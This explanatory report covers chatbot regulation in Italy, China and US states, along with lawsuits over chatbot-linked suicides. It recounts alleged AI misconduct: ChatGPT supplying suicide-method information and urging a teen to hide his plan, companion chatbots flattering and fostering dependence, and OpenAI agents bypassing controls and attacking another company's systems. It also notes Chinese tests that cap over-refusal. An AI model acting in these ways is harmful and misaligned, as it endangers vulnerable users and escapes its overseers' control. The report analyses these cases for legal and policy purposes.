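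A court in Rome suspended the fine on OpenAI on March 21, 2025, and annulled it on March 18, 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The paper's subtitle describes the European record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors", a count that appears to leave out the fine over Replika.

The court annulled the fine on jurisdictional grounds, without finding that OpenAI had obeyed the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment takes the lead in cases against it. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when the Garante acted in March 2023. According to Rijo's *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*, the court ruled that Italy lost jurisdiction when OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, before the Garante reached its decision. The rule sensibly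 spares companies separate proceedings in every member state. But on the court's reading, a company under investigation can move its case to another regulator by opening an office there before the first one finishes, which makes a slow investigation much less threatening than an emergency order.

### China's measures on generative AI

China had begun to regulate AI on the internet before ChatGPT appeared. Its rules for recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and its rules for synthetic media followed in January 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI on April 11, 2023, the same day that the Garante set its conditions for OpenAI. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on August 15.

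The measures cover services that generate content for the public in China. They don't apply when a company trains a model and tests it internally, but the company may need a security assessment and a filing with the regulator before offering the model to the public. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, explains that this requirement builds on a category from the 2022 rules, services capable of shaping public opinion or mobilizing people. Under those rules, such services must file their algorithms and undergo a security assessment. A chatbot open to everyone is likely to belong to that category.

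A Chinese standards committee, TC260, published guidance in February 2024 that indicates what the assessment involves. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of another sample, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass simply by making its chatbot avoid politics.

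The measures mainly concerned content safety, the governance of algorithms and data protection, according to *China's new AI rules*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Some of the duties, such as those concerning personal information and discrimination, would be familiar to a European regulator. But "content safety" includes protecting the state. Services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate calls to subvert state power, so the check before release is also a form of political censorship.

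### China's rules for companion chatbots

The Cyberspace Administration published a second draft, on chatbots that imitate people, on December 27, 2025. Singer and Sheehan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described it as a significant expansion of Chinese AI policy beyond content controls to addiction and other psychological harms. The draft caused heated discussion among people who work on AI in China, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

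China's final rules are narrower than the draft. The draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), covered any product that simulates a human personality and interacts emotionally with people. The final measures, which five agencies issued on April 10, 2026, cover only "ongoing" emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they exempt customer service, question answering, work assistants and education if these don't involve ongoing emotional interaction. It is unclear whether the measures cover a general assistant that a lonely person has started to treat as a friend.

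The measures took effect on July 15, 2026, and go well beyond disclosure. Operators may not offer virtual partners or virtual relatives to minors, and they need a parent's consent to offer children under 14 any other service of this kind. They must not flatter users to the point of making them dependent, or aim to replace real social contact with their products. When a user asks to leave, the chatbot must end the conversation without trying to prolong it. The full text is available in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

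If a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, the operator must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact, whose details it is supposed to collect at registration. A major financial loss triggers the same duty. After every two hours of continuous use, the operator must remind the user of the time. Latham & Watkins says this reminder is required only for users who seem dependent, but City-Yuwa's translation has no such condition.

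Most of these rules address real concerns, and since 2025 American states have adopted laws about some of the same ones. But the rules also include the usual political controls. The list of banned content starts with threats to national security, subversion, separatism and "historical nihilism", a label for accounts of the past that the Communist Party rejects. Suicide and self-harm come later. This combination is troubling in a companion chatbot because people tell it things they may tell nobody else. Operators have to protect users' privacy while looking for signs of crisis, but software that can find those signs can also detect political dissent in private conversations.

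An operator must assess its own service and send a report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches the service, adds human-like features or makes major changes. It must do so again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Officials review the reports every year and can order a new assessment or inspect the company. App stores must check whether an app has completed the required steps, and refuse or remove apps that break the rules. The app store requirement is probably the most effective part of the scheme, because a small operator that provincial officials might never contact still can't easily reach the public without an app store.

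### Speed, scope and enforcement

China's measures on companion chatbots took effect only 200 days after the draft, whereas the EU needed more than five years to get from its first draft to a working disclosure rule. The main reason is that Chinese agencies can issue such measures themselves, while an EU regulation needs agreement between Parliament and the member states' governments. The EU's regulation also gave companies two years to prepare. European lawmakers can work faster under a deadline, and they passed the omnibus in about eight months. But China's speed has a drawback, since the agencies that wrote the measures didn't have to persuade an elected opposition that banning "historical nihilism" protects people.

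The EU's disclosure rule covers nearly every chatbot but imposes few requirements. China's measures on companion chatbots cover fewer products and regulate users' relationship with the chatbot, including how long people talk and how they leave. The EU is stricter about risks in the most capable models, which it regulates regardless of which product uses them, while China's measures apply mainly to services that companies offer to the public.

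Fines are much larger in the EU than in China. The highest fine in China's companion measures is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, and applies when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. The EU's 3 percent would come to $300 million for a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover. But Chinese officials can also summon a company's head, stop the company from registering new users or order it to end the service, and a company that depends on official goodwill is unlikely to defy them just because the fine is small. In Italy, too, an order had more effect than a fine. OpenAI made changes within a month of the emergency order against ChatGPT, but it challenged the €15 million fine in court and won.

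Regulation in China and the European Union has delayed some products. Baidu, a Chinese search company, showed its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on August 31, about two weeks after the generative AI measures took effect. Baidu may have needed some of those months to finish the product, so regulation may not explain the whole delay. In June 2023 Google postponed Bard's launch in the EU after Ireland's data protection authority complained that it had not received an assessment of the privacy risks. Bard arrived there on July 13, almost four months after its release in the United States and Britain. Meta's assistant reached the EU in March 2025, a year and a half after its American launch. Both European delays were due more to the GDPR than to the AI Act, whose disclosure rule for chatbots was not yet in force.

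The Chinese procedure seems to have become routine. The Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. So Chinese companies were going through a government check before release when American companies faced none, although opponents of American regulation often warn that China would overtake a slower United States.

These delays affected where people could use chatbots more than how fast companies developed them. Google kept Bard available in the United States while it answered questions from regulators in Dublin, and OpenAI kept working while ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy. A rule that applies in one market mostly gives companies a reason to launch elsewhere first. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk could work differently, because developers have little reason to train a separate model for Europe, and any extra testing they do for the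 AI Office would benefit users everywhere. The AI Office has been able to enforce those duties for only four months.

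## Lawsuits over deaths and other harms linked to chatbots

American courts did some of the work that regulators were doing in Europe and China. A person who can plausibly claim that a product injured them can sue its maker without waiting for a legislature to pass a new law. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the maker of a companion chatbot over her son's suicide. Two years later, OpenAI alone faced dozens of private lawsuits, and ten state attorneys general had also sued it.

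Plaintiffs in these lawsuits ask judges and juries to decide whether a company should have checked a user's age, ended a conversation or tested a model for longer. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held a chatbot company liable for a death after a trial. Most of what the public knows about users' conversations with the chatbots therefore comes from complaints, which plaintiffs' lawyers write to win their cases.

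### Garcia v. Character Technologies

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarizes Garcia's allegations about the origins of Character.AI. In 2021 the Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas asked to release LaMDA, a model the company was keeping from the public, and Google refused on safety and fairness grounds. They left that November, founded Character Technologies, and launched Character.AI about a year later. In August 2024 Google made a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired them both. If these allegations are right, Google's refusal delayed the release of such a product only until the engineers who disagreed had built one elsewhere.

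Character.AI lets people talk with "Characters", which imitate celebrities, fictional people or professionals such as therapists. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded it in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly with Characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the exchanges were romantic or sexual. Over the next months he became withdrawn and quit his basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found the phone and told a Character named Daenerys that he would come home to her. The chatbot asked him to come as soon as possible, and he took his own life moments later.

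Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Her claims included negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and strict product liability, which applies even to a maker that was careful. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others proceed.

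The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case because users have a right to receive what the Characters write. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She reasoned that speech must be expressive, and that the defendants had compared Characters to video game characters without explaining why words strung together by a language model are expressive. She relied partly on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful.

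*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, calls this clearly wrong, since stringing words together is what speech is. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech group FIRE, warned that if AI output has no protection, the government will have almost unlimited power over what chatbots may tell people. Goldman and FIRE probably have the better argument on this point. People use chatbots to learn and argue about politics, and a state that could censor the answers could censor much of what its citizens read. But a ruling that the output was speech would not necessarily have ended Garcia's case, because American law already allows lawsuits over some speech, such as fraud and defamation.

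Conway also had to decide whether Character.AI was a product, because strict product liability doesn't cover services. Calling a chatbot a product brings in a well-developed body of law that some consider highly punitive, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, so Conway counted the app as a product only to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from its design, not from the ideas the Characters expressed. The design claims concerned features such as the lack of age checks, the missing tools for reporting problems and the Characters' human mannerisms.

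Goldman considers this division illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. This objection is too strong for age checks, which a company can add without changing any conversation. It works better against claims about flattery. A model's tendency to agree with its user comes from its training, which looks like design, but shows only in what the model writes. Goldman also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring them. A month later, the Supreme Court weakened that argument by upholding a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites.

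The ruling also kept Google in the case, on the theory that it had supplied a component of the app and knowingly assisted its maker. In *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a Google spokesperson told Law360 that Google and the app's maker were entirely separate and that Google had not designed or managed the app. Goldman feared that the component theory could make any developer strictly liable for whatever other companies build on its model, and that developers would respond by refusing to share their models. But the theory would also give developers a reason to check who is paying to use their models.

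In January 2026 Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia on confidential terms. No jury considered whether the app had caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Lawyers can still cite her ruling, but other courts don't have to follow it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* quotes heavily from his chat logs. The quotations are probably accurate, but the family's lawyers chose them.

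According to the complaint, Adam was telling ChatGPT about loneliness and anxiety by late fall. In the following months, it gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help him write a note to his parents. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plan and stop him, it urged him to keep the sign hidden. His use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. OpenAI's automated checks flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but the system never ended a conversation, according to the complaint. ChatGPT does refuse some requests outright, such as those for the full text of a copyrighted book.

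The Raines argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to keep people talking. It remembered personal details by default, often ended its replies with an offer to continue, expressed empathy in the first person, and flattered users. To support the claim about flattery, the complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update it released in late April 2025, after Adam's death, so the quote is weak evidence about the version he used.

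In their complaint, the Raines also describe how OpenAI changed its written rules for the model. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced them with an instruction to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it moved self-harm from the list of prohibited content to a section that called for extra care. The Raines describe this as dismantling a ban on any discussion of suicide. But the 2022 guidelines, as quoted in the complaint, covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which is narrower. There is also a reasonable case for not ending a conversation with a person in distress. The rules still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm, and if the chat logs are accurate, it broke that rule repeatedly.

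Third, the complaint alleges that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch forward to May 13, 2024, the day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. Adam died eleven months after the launch, and OpenAI could have tested and corrected the model at any time before then, so its decision to leave the model as it was may matter more than the rushed launch.

More time for testing might not have helped if OpenAI had spent it on the wrong tests. In their complaint, the Raines infer from the system card for GPT-5, a later model, that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o mainly with single questions. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on those tests for handling requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5 percent when OpenAI later tested it in conversations of several turns. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long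 conversations. Microsoft had seen Bing Chat go wrong in long sessions in February 2023, so OpenAI had good reason to test for this before releasing GPT-4o.

OpenAI at first said it was saddened by Adam's death, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (2025). In its formal answer, filed in November 2025, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that Adam had been at risk long before he used the program, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use, for example by getting around its safeguards. Both sides could be right about the messages, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a hotline and still give dangerous replies in between.

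The case is now part of a larger proceeding. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge ordered 13 lawsuits against OpenAI to be coordinated on January 30, 2026, though later accounts list 12. One judge will handle the evidence and legal questions the cases share. The court does not appear to have set a trial date or ruled on whether OpenAI is liable.

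The lawyers' request for coordination described eight of the cases, five of them over deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a legal blog, gives the ages of the dead as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three of the five were adults, so parental controls and rules for minors would not have protected them.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from many lawsuits over what their users post. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory review, the person it defames can sue the user but generally not the website.

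Section 230 can protect companies even from claims of false advertising. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a lawsuit that accused Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe although it contained many scam apps, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The judge held that Section 230 barred the claims but allowed the plaintiffs to revise them. State officials now accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety too, but other companies had made the scam apps in Google's store, whereas OpenAI made its own chatbot.

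Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot depends on who provides the text it writes. A company can argue that its model learned from other people's writing and only responds to what a user types, somewhat as a search engine shows extracts from other websites. Opponents can argue that the sentences are new. The law does not protect anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information, and it is hard to see who besides the company wrote ChatGPT's replies to Adam Raine, who typed only the questions. At a Supreme Court hearing in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law doesn't protect text composed by AI, but the Court did not decide the question.

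The argument against applying Section 230 is stronger for most of what a companion chatbot writes. Section 230 would fit better when a chatbot with a search tool quotes a web page word for word. A plaintiff can also try to avoid the dispute by suing over a design choice, such as the lack of age checks, rather than over what the chatbot wrote.

The two main defenses also conflict. To claim free-speech rights as a speaker, a company must argue that the chatbot's words are the company's own expression, but to use Section 230 it must argue that they came from someone else. Character Technologies instead relied on its users' right to receive the words, which let it avoid saying who had written them. Eric Goldman notes that this meant giving up some of its strongest First Amendment arguments.

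In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Lawsuits by state officials

State attorneys general can sue under consumer protection laws without showing that a chatbot caused a particular death. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against the company, which share lawyers and long identical passages. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

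The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the alleged harms, which include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of rushing releases without enough testing. They cite the app's age ratings of 12 and 13 as evidence that the company created a false impression of safety, along with a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which they say it did not keep.

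Besides money, the states want the courts to make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works. Some also want limits on the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). It would be very unusual for a county judge to supervise such limits under a law against deceptive business practices. OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections that many rivals lack, including parental controls and break reminders, and that it wants policies for the whole industry and "not just one company".

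The states have a recent example to follow. In August 2026, Meta agreed to settle similar claims about children's safety on social media. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts the settlement at $18 billion, while Newsroom America reports that this legal approach won $942 million from Meta.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, mainly over its testing of AI agents rather than chatbot conversations. Some of the agents had attacked another company's systems in July. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but disclosed only 27 to the public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He also alleges unfair business practices and public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a community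 shares. In August, OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents bypassed controls and said it was strengthening its safeguards.

California is asking for $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. A hundred violations would cost them $500,000 in total, a negligible sum for OpenAI, while a million would cost $5 billion. The penalty will therefore depend heavily on whether a court counts each misleading statement once or once for every person it misled.

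The nuisance claim may be hard to win. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against social media companies, as Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reported. But an attorney general has broader powers than a school district, and Bonta's case concerns a different kind of harm.

### Lawsuits as a substitute for rules

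Plaintiffs can challenge a chatbot's design features even if no statute mentions them. The Raines, for example, sued over memory features and flattery. The family asked for mandatory age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Chatbot laws impose similar duties. Plaintiffs can also demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which could show how long a company actually tested a model. A settlement before trial may keep that evidence private.

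The biggest weakness of lawsuits is that they are slow. Garcia's case ended almost two years after her son's death, whereas the Italian regulator obtained changes to ChatGPT in four weeks. Companies may act before a verdict, and OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, a year after the Raines sued. But new state laws were arriving in the same period, so the change can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

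Causation is also hard to prove. Suicide usually has several causes, and a jury can't know what Adam Raine would have done without ChatGPT. The complaint quotes him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But plaintiffs generally don't have to prove that a product was the only cause, and juries sometimes accept such claims. In June 2026 a Los Angeles judge upheld a $6 million verdict for a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

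Settlements compensate families but leave the legal questions open. A company that fears a bad precedent has a reason to settle its weakest cases and go to trial in its strongest. Similar claims against OpenAI are before courts in nine states, and those courts may disagree about what the company should have done. A statute can set one standard in advance, at least within a state.

Lawsuits are also not enough on their own to slow a race. In principle, the threat of damages should make rushing less attractive to every competitor. But the reward for speed is immediate, while damages are uncertain and years away. According to the complaint, OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year after GPT-4o's launch. Even a verdict ten times the size of the one against Meta and Google would be 0.03 percent of that gain. Damages on the scale of the reported $18 billion settlement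 would be harder to ignore, but a start-up without that much to lose might take the risk anyway.

The lawsuits have probably had their greatest effect through politics. The Raines' complaint gave legislators a detailed account of how a chatbot could fail a teenager, and California has since named a law after their son.

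## State laws on chatbots in the United States

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 1119, the law named after Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026. It rewrites the protections for minors in SB 243, a California law that had been in force for eight months. By then eleven other states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Some were stricter than SB 243, and several came from bills that followed a common template, which Google supported in at least three states.

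*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compared twelve states' laws as they stood on September 1. All require operators to tell users they are dealing with AI and to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide. The laws differ more over which chatbots they cover and how hard an operator must try to find out a user's age.

### California's first law and a vetoed bill

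In its 2025 state budget, New York became the first state to regulate companion chatbots, Pluribus News reported. The rules required operators to remind users regularly that they were not talking to a human, and to refer anyone who expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service.

California's SB 243 became law on October 13, 2025, and took effect in January 2026. In *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, Gluck (2026) considers its requirements the most limited among the laws of California, Oregon and Washington. An operator has to say that its chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. It may not run the chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and the protocol must include referrals to a crisis line. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take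 reasonable measures against sexual images and against replies that directly tell the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

SB 243 also includes a private right of action, which lets injured people sue under the law themselves rather than rely on officials to enforce it. They can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

A referral rule would probably have made little difference to Adam Raine, since OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly told him to seek help. The requirement to prevent harmful content is more relevant to his case, but SB 243 leaves most details of the protocol to the operator.

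A second bill, AB 1064, would have gone much further by barring companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Tech groups preferred SB 243, according to LexisNexis' *CA Policymakers Zero in on Chatbots* (2025). Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, arguing that such broad restrictions might end up banning minors from using chatbots altogether.

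This worry was reasonable, because a determined user can get nearly any language model to produce something harmful. A company that took the word "capable" seriously might have had to exclude everyone under 18. Connecticut has since passed a law with a similar test. According to Tobey and colleagues, it forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot is capable of specified harmful interactions. The law takes effect in 2027 and should show whether companies respond by improving their chatbots or by excluding teenagers.

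### What SB 1119 requires

SB 1119 combined the two Californian efforts. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, wrote it with Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. OpenAI supported the bill while the Raines were suing the company. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), an April letter from a business coalition, called the bill an important step in the right direction but opposed it unless legislators amended it.

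An earlier draft of the bill would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to minors, as the successive versions on CalMatters (2026) show. This requirement was close to a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and it would have let families sue over dangers that the statute did not list. Legislators removed it, along with punitive damages and a yearly public report on the audits. The final bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*.

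Most duties in the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, begin on July 1, 2027. An operator must determine which users are under 18, normally from an age bracket that the device's operating system or app store sends to the app. It can instead apply the protections for children to everyone.

**Risk assessment.** An operator that lets children use its chatbots must assess the risks to them before it makes a new or substantially modified chatbot available in California. The written assessment must summarize the results of "any evaluation" of four kinds of harm: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and illegal discrimination. The word "any" leaves some doubt about whether the operator has to test for all four. The operator must then take reasonable measures against the risks it identifies.

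The assessment must also describe the operator's methods. If the operator used only public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, it must justify not running other tests. This addresses a weakness in testing, since single-question tests had missed GPT-4o's problems in longer conversations. SB 1119 doesn't require tests of long conversations, but an operator that skips them must still describe in writing what it tested instead.

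**Time limits.** By default, a child can use a companion chatbot for one hour at a time and for two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots. Only a parent can change these limits, through an account linked to the child's, so a 17-year-old whose parents never link an account is limited to two hours a day until turning 18. The defaults also turn off push notifications and, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations.

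**Alerts to parents.** When an operator determines that there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, the law requires it to do at least one of two things: notify the parent, if the accounts are linked and the notice would not put the child in serious danger, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. An operator can therefore comply without telling the parents, although Padilla's office describes the law as requiring notice to a parent. The operator does have to notify the parents, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. It must also keep the relevant records for at least three years, which would help a family that wanted to sue.

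There is a case for giving operators this choice. Some children are in danger because of their parents, and a teenager who expects the chatbot to report everything may stop mentioning suicide to it. But a crisis line only helps children who are willing to use it.

**Independent audit.** An outside auditor must check the operator's compliance by January 1, 2029, or before the operator's first public release if that is later, and then every two years. The lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. The operator sends a summary to the attorney general, who can demand the full report for cause, and posts a shorter summary online. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption spares small businesses a large expense, but it probably covers most makers of companion apps, perhaps including Character Technologies. Companion apps are the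 products most clearly designed to form relationships with users.

Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from doing many things with children, including simulating romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, flattering the child excessively and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If an operator negligently left the time limits off for 100,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $500 million.

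The new law gives families less power to enforce it than it gives prosecutors. A child who suffers actual harm can sue over matters such as the default settings or the crisis protocol, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and the law doesn't guarantee minimum damages, as SB 243 does with its $1,000 minimum.

The switch from SB 243 to SB 1119 also seems to leave a gap in California's rules for known minors. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's rules without giving a separate date for the deletion, so the deletion should take effect on January 1, 2027, as most new Californian laws do, six months before the replacement rules start. Unless legislators fix this, California will not require break reminders for minors in the first half of 2027, although the suicide protocol will still apply to users of all ages.

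### New York's unsafe features

New York's second chatbot law regulates conversations more closely than California's does. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), bars operators from providing twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature to minors.

Few people would defend some of the banned features, such as promoting suicide or encouraging a child to keep the conversations secret. The ban also covers things people do in ordinary conversation. A chatbot may not present its output as a personal opinion, flatter a minor, ask about the minor's feelings without being prompted, or imply a personal or professional relationship with the minor. The attorney general can extend the ban to other features that simulate companionship, and can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully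 obtained data.

Jim Steyer, who runs the watchdog group Common Sense Media, called New York's ban "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Gluck told Levy that several of the ban's categories were broad or undefined, which made it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins. For example, if a 15-year-old asks a tutoring chatbot whether the opening of an essay works, a favorable answer could count as an opinion or as flattery. A chatbot that introduces itself as the student's tutor has also implied a professional relationship. The attorney general can write rules to settle such cases, but the ban may take effect first.

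The restriction on memory could do more damage. A chatbot may not use information about a user's health or personal matters from any earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has thought about suicide, and on Wednesday asks how many painkillers are too many. The chatbot is far more likely to treat the question as an emergency if it can use Monday's conversation. New York's text has no exception for this, whereas California lets operators keep information they need for the child's safety. New York's legislators had good reason to worry about memory, given the Raines' allegations, but they should have included a similar exception.

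### Oregon and Washington

Washington and Oregon passed their laws within days of each other in March 2026, and both take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Bob Ferguson signed Washington's on March 24, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). The law requires a notice that the chatbot is not human at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours after that, or every hour for minors. It also prohibits certain techniques for prolonging an emotional relationship with a minor, such as discouraging breaks or presenting a purchase as necessary to maintain the relationship.

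If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2026) requires the operator to use clinical best practices to decide how the chatbot intervenes further. This is the most useful part of the law, and it fits the Raine case better than anything in SB 243. But Gluck points out that the law does not define "additional intervention", so an operator can't be sure whether another message is enough or a human has to step in.

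Nobody publicly testified against Oregon's SB 1546, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* (2026). The law firm warned businesses that the bill contains ambiguous terms and lets people sue for damages of $1,000 per violation. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* called it the first chatbot law with "real enforcement teeth", although California's SB 243 already let injured people sue for the same amount.

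Vague wording in a law is riskier for a business when thousands of users can sue than when a single official decides which cases to bring. Legislators can reduce the risk by having an official explain the terms in advance. In August 2026, Colorado's attorney general proposed rules that would do this. Under them, the attorney general would consider how well an operator had tested and monitored its safeguards when deciding whether its measures were "reasonable". Tobey and colleagues think the rules could influence how courts elsewhere read similar laws.

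### Whether a law covers a homework helper

Each of these laws applies only to chatbots that meet its definition. California's definition covers a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It doesn't depend on what the chatbot is for, although California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes companion chatbots as tools that simulate human connection. Oregon's definition depends on how the chatbot behaves, and Idaho's depends partly on where the company deploys it.

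A search engine might, for example, include a homework helper. A student who searches for help with fractions can open a panel and chat with the helper. It explains each step, remembers that the student confused numerators and denominators last week, and offers encouragement.

California's law probably covers the helper, because it is human-like and has a memory, and a lonely student could easily start telling it about other things. Putting it inside a search engine makes no difference. The company would struggle to invoke the exception for chatbots used only for productivity and analysis of source information if the helper also chats about the student's day. SB 1119 exempts chatbots that colleges offer exclusively for educational use, but not those that high schools offer. The definition probably wouldn't cover a helper that answered each question in a neutral tone and kept no memory of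 it.

Oregon's law probably does not cover the helper. A chatbot counts as a companion under the law only if its design simulates a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. The helper does only the first. If the company added a feature that asked students how they felt about an upcoming exam and then discussed their worries, the helper might meet all three conditions. The company could still rely on Oregon's exemption for software that operates solely for education, but only if the helper refused to talk about anything else.

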